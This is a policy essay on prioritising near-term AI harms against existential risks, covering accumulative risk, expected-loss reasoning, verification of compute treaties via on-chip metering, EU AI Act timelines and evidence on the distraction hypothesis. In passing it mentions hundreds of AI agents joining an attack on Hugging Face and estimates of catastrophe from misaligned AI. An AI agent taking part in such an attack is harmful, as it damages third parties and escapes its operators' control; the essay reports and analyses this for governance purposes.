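Critics of the AI industry focus less on when a risk might occur than on who benefits from discussing it. Loi and colleagues argue that superintelligence is a convenient danger for AI companies to discuss, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. The discussion costs the companies nothing in the near term, and they can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding liability for the harm their products and data centres do now.

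Loi and colleagues also think such talk makes building superintelligence seem inevitable, when it is a choice. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as confident that the company knows how to build AGI. In their view, once people accept that superintelligence is coming, they discuss how to align it with human values and stop discussing whether anyone should build it, and under what rules.

Lazar and colleagues suspected the industry leaders who had signed the extinction statement of wanting to profit from a dangerous technology and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They thought the regulations those leaders proposed would entrench the leaders' own power. They also argued that anyone who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody should shut down their data centres at once. Since the leaders hadn't done so, Lazar and colleagues inferred that most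 signatories thought the danger was some way off, and concluded that more urgent risks should come first.

That inference is weaker than it looks. A chief executive might believe that the danger is close but keep building, thinking that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same systems first. This may be a bad excuse, but it doesn't show that the executive is insincere. In any case, the size of a risk doesn't depend on the motives of the people who warn about it.

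*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also doubts that talk of extinction gave executives their influence. They already had money and access, and executives in other industries have dominated policy debates about their own products for decades. Tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down the risks. Exaggerating a risk would be an odd way to avoid regulation, since frightened politicians tend to want more of it. The AI industry is also divided on the risk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, has dismissed the idea of an AI doomsday.

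The critics have a stronger point about how people describe accidents. If newspapers report that an AI "went rogue", readers may forget that a company chose to run it. The Attorney General of California objects to this, dismissing "science fiction fantasies" of rogue systems and calling the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of OpenAI's decisions. But the lawsuit concerns some of the most capable agents yet built. This suggests that officials can stop firms from blaming advanced AI by holding them responsible for what it does, which they can't do if they leave the subject for later. California is also seeking civil penalties, which weakens the claim that such risks cost companies nothing in the near term.

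Accountability thus supports assigning more staff to enforcement against companies and public bodies that make decisions now. Some of those decisions concern lending software and others the next frontier model, so the argument doesn't apply only to near-term issues. Lazar and colleagues themselves wanted the public to decide whether there was "a democratic majority" for building godlike systems at all. They wanted people to ask this immediately, although it concerns the most distant issue on the agenda.

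AlgorithmWatch also argues that concern about extinction takes money and attention away from present harms. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, needs evidence about budgets and laws as well as motives.

### Accumulation

The other four arguments set present harms against a future catastrophe. The last one says that present harms could cause the catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "decisive" for the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the accumulative alternative, many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A disturbance such as a trading error spreads to connected systems, whose reactions make it worse. Past a certain threshold, a small additional disturbance has a very large effect.

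Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust one another or their governments, so unrest spreads and countries fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without these earlier problems might have recovered from the same blackout after a few terrible weeks.

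Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reach a similar view using the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor. A risk factor need not be an existential threat itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. For example, if recommendation algorithms spread false claims about vaccines, the next pandemic may kill more people. If rivalry over AI raises tension between nuclear powers, war becomes more likely. By their count, AI's effect on relations between states bears on five of six recognised sources of existential risk, while its effect on relations between states and citizens bears only on the risk of a lasting repressive regime.

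People whose main concern is catastrophe can accept this argument without changing their values. Suppose the chance of a severe global shock is 2 percent a year, and the chance that society fails to recover from one is 5 percent. The yearly risk of an unrecoverable collapse is then 0.1 percent (0.02 × 0.05). If a decade of disinformation and distrust raises the chance of failing to recover to 10 percent, the yearly risk doubles to 0.2 percent, even though shocks are no more likely. Repairing the damage would halve the risk again, whether the shock was a pandemic, a war or an AI, so even someone who cares only about preventing extinction would have a reason to fund an electoral commission.

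The idea also appears in research on existential risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which examines how incremental AI development could become an existential risk, cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. It also quotes a 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom described humanity slowly losing its potential or its core values. Bostrom thought near-term choices might determine whether this happened, even if the process took a long time. Loi and colleagues, who are critical of longtermism, describe a compatible chain of events in which human rights violations erode democracy, and a weakened democracy can't coordinate against existential threats. They say longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than misaligned AI.

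The accumulation argument justifies a larger share for only some near-term issues. Unfair insurance premiums would count only if they were common enough to undermine trust in institutions; otherwise they would be a problem of justice alone. Attacks on power grids, disinformation during emergencies and the loss of independent courts would rank much higher. An agency that accepted the argument might have to reorder its near-term band as well as enlarge it.

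### What the accumulation argument lacks

The evidence is thin. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and she says researchers still have to model how the disruptions interact and check those models against historical data. Nobody has established where the critical thresholds lie, or which signs would show that a society was approaching one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any comparison of sizes drawn from their diagram "speculative at best". They also leave out ways AI might make society more resilient, such as faster vaccine design, so their paper can't show whether the net effect is good or bad.

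Some evidence supports individual links in the chain. Stasi spying left lasting distrust, which fits the early part. But East Germany's loss of trust did not lead to a collapse of civilisation, and past societies have recovered from much worse. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports both sides, because the shock spread quickly but most of the affected systems recovered within a few years.

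Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why better evidence is hard to get. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, breaks no rule and would not alarm a safety reviewer, but after months of them the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation. If the person is isolated, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the isolation may have led them to the chatbot. Average results can also mislead, because the same product may help one user and harm another. Li and colleagues note that some studies found that people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion.

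Such difficulties are not evidence that the risk is either absent or present. Studies that followed users for years alongside a suitable comparison group would help test the first links in the chain. To test the later links, researchers could compare how well countries with more and less AI-driven disinformation cope with similar emergencies.

Even if the accumulation argument were confirmed, it would not justify working only on near-term issues. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the final blow is a cyberattack by AI, and small laboratories are also using AI to make deadlier pathogens. An agency that devoted all its resources to rebuilding trust would have done nothing to prevent either. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends both a network of bodies to watch for accumulating damage in each sector and central oversight of the most advanced AI.

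## Reasons to start on distant issues early: severity and lead time

An issue that is years away may still need work this year. The harm might be so large that even a small chance of it matters, or the remedy might take so long to build that work has to begin well before the issue arrives.

### Severity

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) takes the severity argument from ordinary risk management. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday.

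Many institutions already decide who has to prove what by comparing the harm each kind of error would do. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain because sending home one heart attack patient is much worse than wasting a bed. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction from AI carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to examine it.

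Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the booster rocket supplier had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the supplier's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

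For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk. This standard is hard to apply because nobody has settled whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a training run, a product release or a year of development. It also covers only how much risk is tolerable, not how many staff to assign to reducing it.

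Expected loss is one way to compare issues for that purpose:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose, for illustration, that biased hiring tools are certain to do $2 billion of harm this year, and that a dangerous AI capability would do $1 trillion of harm if it arrived. The two expected losses are equal if the capability has a 0.2 percent chance of arriving this year ($2 billion ÷ $1 trillion). Above that probability, the capability has the larger expected loss and ranks first.

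But an agency can't prevent all of either loss, so it should compare how much loss its work would prevent in each case. Suppose a year of enforcement prevents $1 billion of the harm from hiring tools, and the same effort on the capability lowers its probability by a hundredth of its value, such as from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. The capability would then rank first only if its probability were above 10 percent, fifty times the earlier threshold.

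| Harm if the capability arrives | Order flips, by expected loss | Order flips, by loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.2% a year | 10% a year |
| $100 billion | 2% a year | 100% a year |

The MIT panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, about 17 percent by 2030, works out at nearly 4 percent a year, which is above both figures in the middle column and below both in the last one. With the table's made-up numbers, ranking the issues by expected loss puts the capability first, while ranking them by what the work achieves puts hiring first. Severity is therefore not enough to decide the order without an estimate of how much good the work would do, and that estimate is very uncertain for the control of advanced AI.

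### Tiny invented probabilities

The usual objection to this reasoning is that it could justify anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger talks someone out of their wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Anyone can claim a one in a billion chance that some piece of software will kill a trillion future people, which comes to a thousand expected deaths. The claimant can then double that figure by imagining twice as many future people, without learning anything new about the software.

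Price accepts that this objection is reasonable in general and says a practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But Price thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities experts give are nowhere near tiny.

This reply seems right about the published estimates. Even the lowest tournament forecast, a 0.01 percent chance that AI kills more than 800 million people by 2030, implies at least 80,000 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. The reply is less convincing about how far to trust those estimates. Loi and colleagues pointed out that they are not frequencies, and that few people can tell a 0.01 percent chance from a 0.001 percent one. Price answers that risk managers always have to use rough and contested probabilities when they cannot avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. An agency could still guard against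 invented risks by asking for an explanation of how the harm would happen and for estimates from several people working independently.

How probable a risk must be to justify action also depends on what the agency would do. Assigning two people to study a possible catastrophe costs little, so a small probability is enough. Halting a whole industry costs far more, so the probability must be much higher. Postponing the *Challenger* launch until warmer weather would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, which is partly why the decision to launch looks so bad. Price recommends that the same community of experts deal with both present and distant risks, and doesn't ask anyone to put the distant ones first.

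### Start-by dates

The second reason to start early is that remedies take time. An issue's start-by date is the date it is likely to arrive minus the lead time, which is the time from the first day of work on a measure until it has an effect.

This example uses the same two issues, again with purely illustrative figures. Biased hiring tools do harm now, and dealing with them takes one year of enforcement work. The dangerous capability has a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and a 50 percent chance within six. The measure against it is international verification, which lets each country check that the others are keeping an agreement and takes five years to set up.

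| Issue | Date used for planning | Lead time | Start-by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tools | Now | 1 year | 1 year ago |
| Dangerous capability, 50% date | In 6 years | 5 years | In 1 year |
| Dangerous capability, 10% date | In 2 years | 5 years | 3 years ago |

An official who plans on the 50 percent date has a year to spare and might reasonably spend it on the governance of hiring tools. But if work on verification starts only after that year, the system won't be ready until year six, when there is an even chance that the capability has already arrived. Few people would accept those odds for a flood barrier. Planning on the 10 percent date is much safer, but to meet it, the work should have started three years ago.

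Work that starts late can still reduce the risk. If the probability that the capability has arrived rises steadily between the two dates, it grows by 10 percentage points a year. Starting today leaves a 40 percent chance that the capability arrives before the verification system, and starting a year from now leaves a 50 percent chance. Starting now instead of in a year therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, whichever date the official uses for planning.

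Those 10 points are the loss from doing the near-term job first. Suppose one team has to do both jobs in turn. If it starts with verification, enforcement against hiring tools waits five years, and at $1 billion of preventable harm a year the delay costs $5 billion. If it starts with hiring tools, verification waits one year, and the delay costs a tenth of what verification would save. Verification should therefore go first only if it would save more than $50 billion. A quick job can be worth doing first even when a slow one matters more, because it delays the slow one so little. In practice the two jobs need different people, lawyers and investigators for hiring tools and mostly engineers and diplomats for verification, so a government can usually start both.

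### How long verification would take

Verification may need a lead time of more than five years. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. One of these, on-chip metering, would add circuits that count a chip's calculations, so an inspector could check how much computing went into training a model. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years. With an eight-year lead time, the work in the example would be two years late even on the 50 percent date.

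Cruder methods are available now. Cloud companies keep billing records that show who used how many chips. Software has identified AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on users trying to hide. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

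### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk, took about three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about 610 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The early start helped, because legislators already had a bill to add the chapter to.

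The table shows when the main parts of the law apply after its entry into force. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Current date | Time since ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | February 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
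| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | August 2026 | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| High-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | 5 years |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 5 years 8 months |

A 2026 amendment moved the last two dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules would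 have applied.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows that CV-sorting software for recruiters is one of the postponed high-risk uses. Job applicants will wait until December 2027 for these protections, more than two years longer than the public waited for rules on the most advanced models. The one year of enforcement in the example is realistic only where a suitable law already exists. Without such a law, a near-term issue can have as long a lead time as a distant one, and its start-by date may be many years in the past.

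The difference between the two sets of rules came mostly from the instruments used. The Commission relied on a code of practice for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 it had not yet requested formal standards. A code is quicker to produce but has less legal force, because only companies that follow the formal standards are legally presumed to comply. Legislators could also act quickly when they had a clear target. The 2026 amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect in December, less than five months after its adoption.

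### Gaps and reversals in the United States

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026 and found that they rarely discussed risks from many AI agents interacting. Six months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. General laws can cover some of this gap, as the Federal Trade Commission's investigation suggests, but there was little sign that the federal government had prepared for this kind of incident.

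American measures also get reversed. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, on exports of advanced chips, never took effect. The government rescinded it in May 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). *Regulating AI* (2026) describes a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress rejected, and calls the resulting policy volatile, with no coherent national framework.

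Planners should allow for the risk that a measure won't last. If passing a measure takes two years and each one has an even chance of surviving, the average wait for one that lasts is four years. Starting early leaves time for a second attempt.

### Testing the timing simulation

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, simulated whether governments gain more by starting sooner or by rolling their rules out faster. The model consists of two S-shaped curves that climb from 0 to 1, with time *t* in years since ChatGPT's launch:

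- the spread of AI through society, *S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(*t* − 1)));
- the share that institutions cover, *I*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*n*(*t* − *L* − *D*/2))), where *n* = 2 ln 9 / *D*.

*L* is the number of years until the rollout starts, at 10 percent coverage, and *D* is the number of years coverage then takes to reach 90 percent. The burden on society is the area between the curves while AI is ahead. Using the AI Act's original dates, Kim set *L* at 1.67 years and *D* at 2. Starting the rollout a year earlier cut the burden by 64.2 percent, while halving its length to one year cut the burden by 30.3 percent.

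The two-to-one ratio comes almost entirely from the formulas. Institutions reach half coverage at *L* + *D*/2, so taking a year off *L* brings that point forward by a year, while taking a year off *D* brings it forward by only six months. This follows from how the curve is defined, so no data about real governments could have changed it. Kim also derives this result, but treats it as evidence that timing matters more.

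The ranking also depends on how long the rollout lasts. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Act will take four years to apply in full. With *D* set at 4, Kim's formulas give a reduction of about 38 percent for starting a year earlier and about 40 percent for halving the rollout, which now removes two years instead of one. For a law like the amended Act, finishing the standards on time might help as much as passing it a year sooner.

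The curve for AI itself is hard to believe. Kim assumes that growth in computing power translates fully into effects on society, and calls this a maximum-pressure scenario. On that assumption, AI has half of its eventual effect by November 2023 and about 98 percent by November 2026, although it had still not caused a large change in total employment. If most of the effects are still to come, a law that started in 2024 was ahead of them, and an extra year would have saved much less.

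The model also assumes that a hurried rule works as well as a careful one and takes no longer to roll out. The EU passed a law before its standards were ready and then had to extend the rollout, which suggests otherwise. In Kim's formula, starting a year earlier doesn't change the halfway point if it makes the rollout two years longer.

Kim warns that the simulation's percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not precise predictions, so the simulation is weak evidence for acting early. The EU's code of practice is better evidence for Kim's suggestion to issue guidelines quickly instead of waiting for a flawless law.

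### The Collingridge dilemma

Kim's model leaves out the main difficulty with acting early, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980.

Hiring software shows how this happens. When ten companies use a new tool, a regulator could ban it with almost no disruption, but too few applicants have been rejected to show whether it discriminates. Five years later thousands of companies may use it, and the statistics may clearly show a bias. By then those companies have let recruiters go and reorganised their personnel departments around the tool, and its maker can afford lobbyists.

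*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem," the tendency of legal institutions to change more slowly than technology. It also notes that people draw opposite lessons from the internet. Supporters of light regulation credit the hands-off policies of the 1990s with creating online commerce, while supporters of precaution blame the same approach to social media for damage to mental health and democracy. Both groups could be right, since a policy can bring large benefits early and great harm later.

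The chance to use chips to verify a treaty may be temporary. Hardware verification is feasible partly because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a government would have to persuade only those companies to add a meter. Ansari argues that this concentration is declining and may last only about as long as the meters take to develop and spread. If so, waiting for proof that a treaty is necessary could make compliance impossible to verify.

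The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend either course.

The choice between acting early and waiting depends mostly on how easily each mistake can be undone. If a regulator waits too long on hiring software, applicants are harmed, but the regulator can still ban the tool and make employers compensate them. If governments wait too long on a capability that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, they might not have conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happens. Rules also differ in how easily they can be undone. A reporting requirement that expires after three years is easy to drop if it turns out to be useless, but an international agency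 with its own treaty and staff is not.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that early rules often aim at the wrong thing, even when the risk is serious. The AI Act's original proposal sorted systems by intended use, and legislators had to add general-purpose models later. If they had passed the proposal unchanged in 2022, they would have acted earlier but missed the systems that soon mattered most.

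Numerical thresholds also go out of date. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold increase in around 20 months. Some researchers have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, but at that pace it would be out of date less than two years after the current one. The Act allows updates but has no formula for making them automatically.

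Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed mandates can write early assumptions into law and limit experiments that would have shown a better approach. Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes in the amendment "more cosmetic than real." In Raposo's view, the EU gained time without fixing the rules, but waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to learn something.

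Rules aimed at fixed categories can also move a harm instead of removing it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to such rules by splitting up or rebranding a product so that it falls outside the regulated category. A vendor might sell its CV-sorting tool as a search function and leave the ranking to the employer's settings. Paz draws this from the general theory of complex systems, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often. Paz also says that some paths become nearly impossible to reverse and that timing matters as much as content, so the paper isn't simply an argument for delay.

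On some issues, a government can wait for clear signs before acting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that policies on labour markets and education can take effect when displacement, wages or productivity visibly change, instead of relying on speculative forecasts. Security and safety policies, by contrast, should respond to demonstrations of what AI can do. Waiting works well for unemployment benefits, because the offices that pay them already exist, but less well for a retraining system that takes three years to build, unless someone prepares the courses and legislation beforehand.

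Another argument for waiting is that governments can't enforce a rule with tools that don't exist. A treaty that relied on on-chip metering could not be enforced today, because engineers have not built a working prototype. It would be a mistake to sign such a treaty and assume that the meters will follow, as the EU assumed its standards would.

But this is an argument against binding obligations, not against starting work. Most of the early work on verification is engineering, such as building a prototype meter and paying people to try to defeat it, and it commits nobody to a treaty. If a prototype failed, diplomats would learn what not to promise. The work also costs little compared with eventually replacing the world's AI chips. A government that isn't sure whether it will ever want such a treaty can therefore fund the prototypes now and decide about the treaty when it knows whether they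 work.

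## Checking whether attention to distant risks displaces work on present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk usually reduces attention to, or action on, the harms AI already does. For example, if a government develops prototype chip meters with money and engineers taken from the team that audits lending software, its preparation for advanced AI leaves today's rejected loan applicants worse off.

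The hypothesis combines four claims:

- public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, misinformation or jobs;
- media coverage: stories about extinction take the place of stories about present harms;
- money: donors and governments pay for work on distant risks with funds that would have gone to present ones;
- lawmakers' time: legislators and diplomats spend hearings, bills and summits on distant risks at the expense of present ones.

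Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a month of front-page stories about extinction might crowd out a story on hiring software without changing the regulator's budget for overseeing that software.

### How the claim developed

In October 2016, Crawford and Calo's *There is a blind spot in AI research* argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Hospitals and courts had such systems, but Crawford and Calo pointed out that there were no agreed methods for assessing their lasting effects on people. They wanted research on, for example, whether predicting crime from past records leads to overpolicing of marginalised communities.

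By 2023, critics were worrying more about regulators and the public than about researchers. In May, after Geoffrey Hinton warned about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on today's problems. In June, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises the editorial as arguing that doomsday stories encourage countries to race, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that these stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

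Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the critics seemed to make the absurd assumption that nobody can worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also held that people could discuss both distant risks and present harms. This answer works well for one person but less well for a parliament with a fixed number of sitting days. Four researchers writing in Noema that summer based their argument on limits of that kind. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have to choose, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. They added that rules written with superintelligence in mind may get in the way of other rules. A limit on releasing models openly might help prevent a runaway system but could also make AI less transparent and protect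 monopolies.

Public talk of extinction then faded. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* said the public had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff kept arguing throughout 2025 that takeover stories divert regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

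Talk of AI causing human extinction returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) repeated the old objection that such talk distracts from the problems AI is actually causing. A month later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, agreed that people should worry about the apocalypse but said it was "stealing all the attention". Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports that Mollick wanted more discussion of policies that encourage firms to use AI to help workers instead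 of replacing them.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that at least some of the companies believe the warnings. But he thinks a decade of such talk has made them richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" each time. He considers the resulting concentration of power very dangerous in itself. On this view, the warnings worsen a present harm as well as drawing attention from it.

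### Public concern: the Zurich experiments

Public concern is the easiest of the four to test by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June.

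Each study had four groups. Three read five headlines with opening lines, all about existential risks for one group, immediate risks for another, and AI's benefits for the third. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main measures were capability (how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it), likelihood within the next ten years, and impact if it happened. Study 1 measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi added the other two measures in Study 2 because they realised that the capability question might mix likelihood with impact. Study 3 also used all three.

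The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines. "Significant" means significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, because they had registered 69 hypotheses and some would probably pass an ordinary test by luck.

| Rating | First measured | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 in Study 1, significant | +0.25, significant |
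| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result. But it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one per category. The p-value in Study 3 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale looks unlikely. One remaining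 uncertainty is that half of the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American.

Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms as more likely. They gave both about the same score for impact. Extinction did not dominate the public's worries in 2024, even among participants who had just read five headlines.

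Five headlines are little exposure, though. When participants in Study 3 rated capability on a ten-point scale, even the effect on existential risk was no longer significant after adjustment. If the headlines only weakly changed people's views on their own subject, they were unlikely to have much effect on anything else. Months of coverage like that of autumn 2026 might have a larger effect, in either direction.

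The control group saw an empty page, so comparing it with the existential group shows the effect of reading about extinction instead of reading nothing. The comparison doesn't measure what readers miss if an editor drops a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction.

The study also can't show much about budgets or laws, because a participant can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, while a minister with ten posts has to divide them between the two. A closer test would ask participants to divide $100 between regulators, and a better one would ask the officials and donors who divide such money. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

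### Attention and money since 2023

Much of the evidence on attention and money in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* comes from a comparison Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald looked at what happened to work on present harms after an open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction made existential risk front-page news that spring.

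In one part, Grunewald used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias, well-known critics and organisations that study present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It was positive for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and negative for copyright and "AI ethics". The effects were small or moderate. The largest was for Bender, with interest in her rising by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation rise in interest in existential risk.

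The method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of interest at once, which Grunewald admits is false. The critics' popularity is also an ambiguous measure, because a critic can become better known by rebutting claims about extinction while having less time to study hiring software. Several gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of alarm, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to answer it.

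The funding evidence consists of grants from two large American foundations to three organisations that work on present harms. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by former Google ethics researchers, is one of them. Dividing each grant by the number of years it covers gives these figures:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
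| Ford to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three rose, but these are only the pairs where the same foundation gave to the same group in both years for a stated period. MacArthur had also given DAIR $1 million for two years in 2021. The comparison lists no successor to that grant, but it does list a new MacArthur grant of $500,000 to the Algorithmic Justice League. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over how many years.

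This rules out a sudden collapse in funding, but it is weak evidence about slower displacement, because foundations take months to decide on a grant and nobody knows how much these groups would have received if extinction had stayed out of the news. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the camp worried about existential risk, called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

Marcus's more recent estimate is that the people he calls doomers have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Even if he is right, that money displaced work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded such work. A donor who switched from malaria nets to AI safety, for example, did not reduce the Algorithmic Justice League's funding. Displacement is more likely where total funding is fixed or falling, as with public research money. Brookings argued in July 2025 that urgent harms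 should come first, especially because researchers had fewer resources.

As for the billions from investors, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm more simply. (One of the paper's seven authors works for a campaigner on these risks, the Future of Life Institute.)

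Crawford and Calo's original claim, about researchers, is harder to check. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals for work on existential risk from AI and kept 81 papers after screening. Even if all those authors would otherwise have studied deployed systems, the loss would have been modest. But much research on existential risk appears on blogs, in books and inside companies, which the search did not cover.

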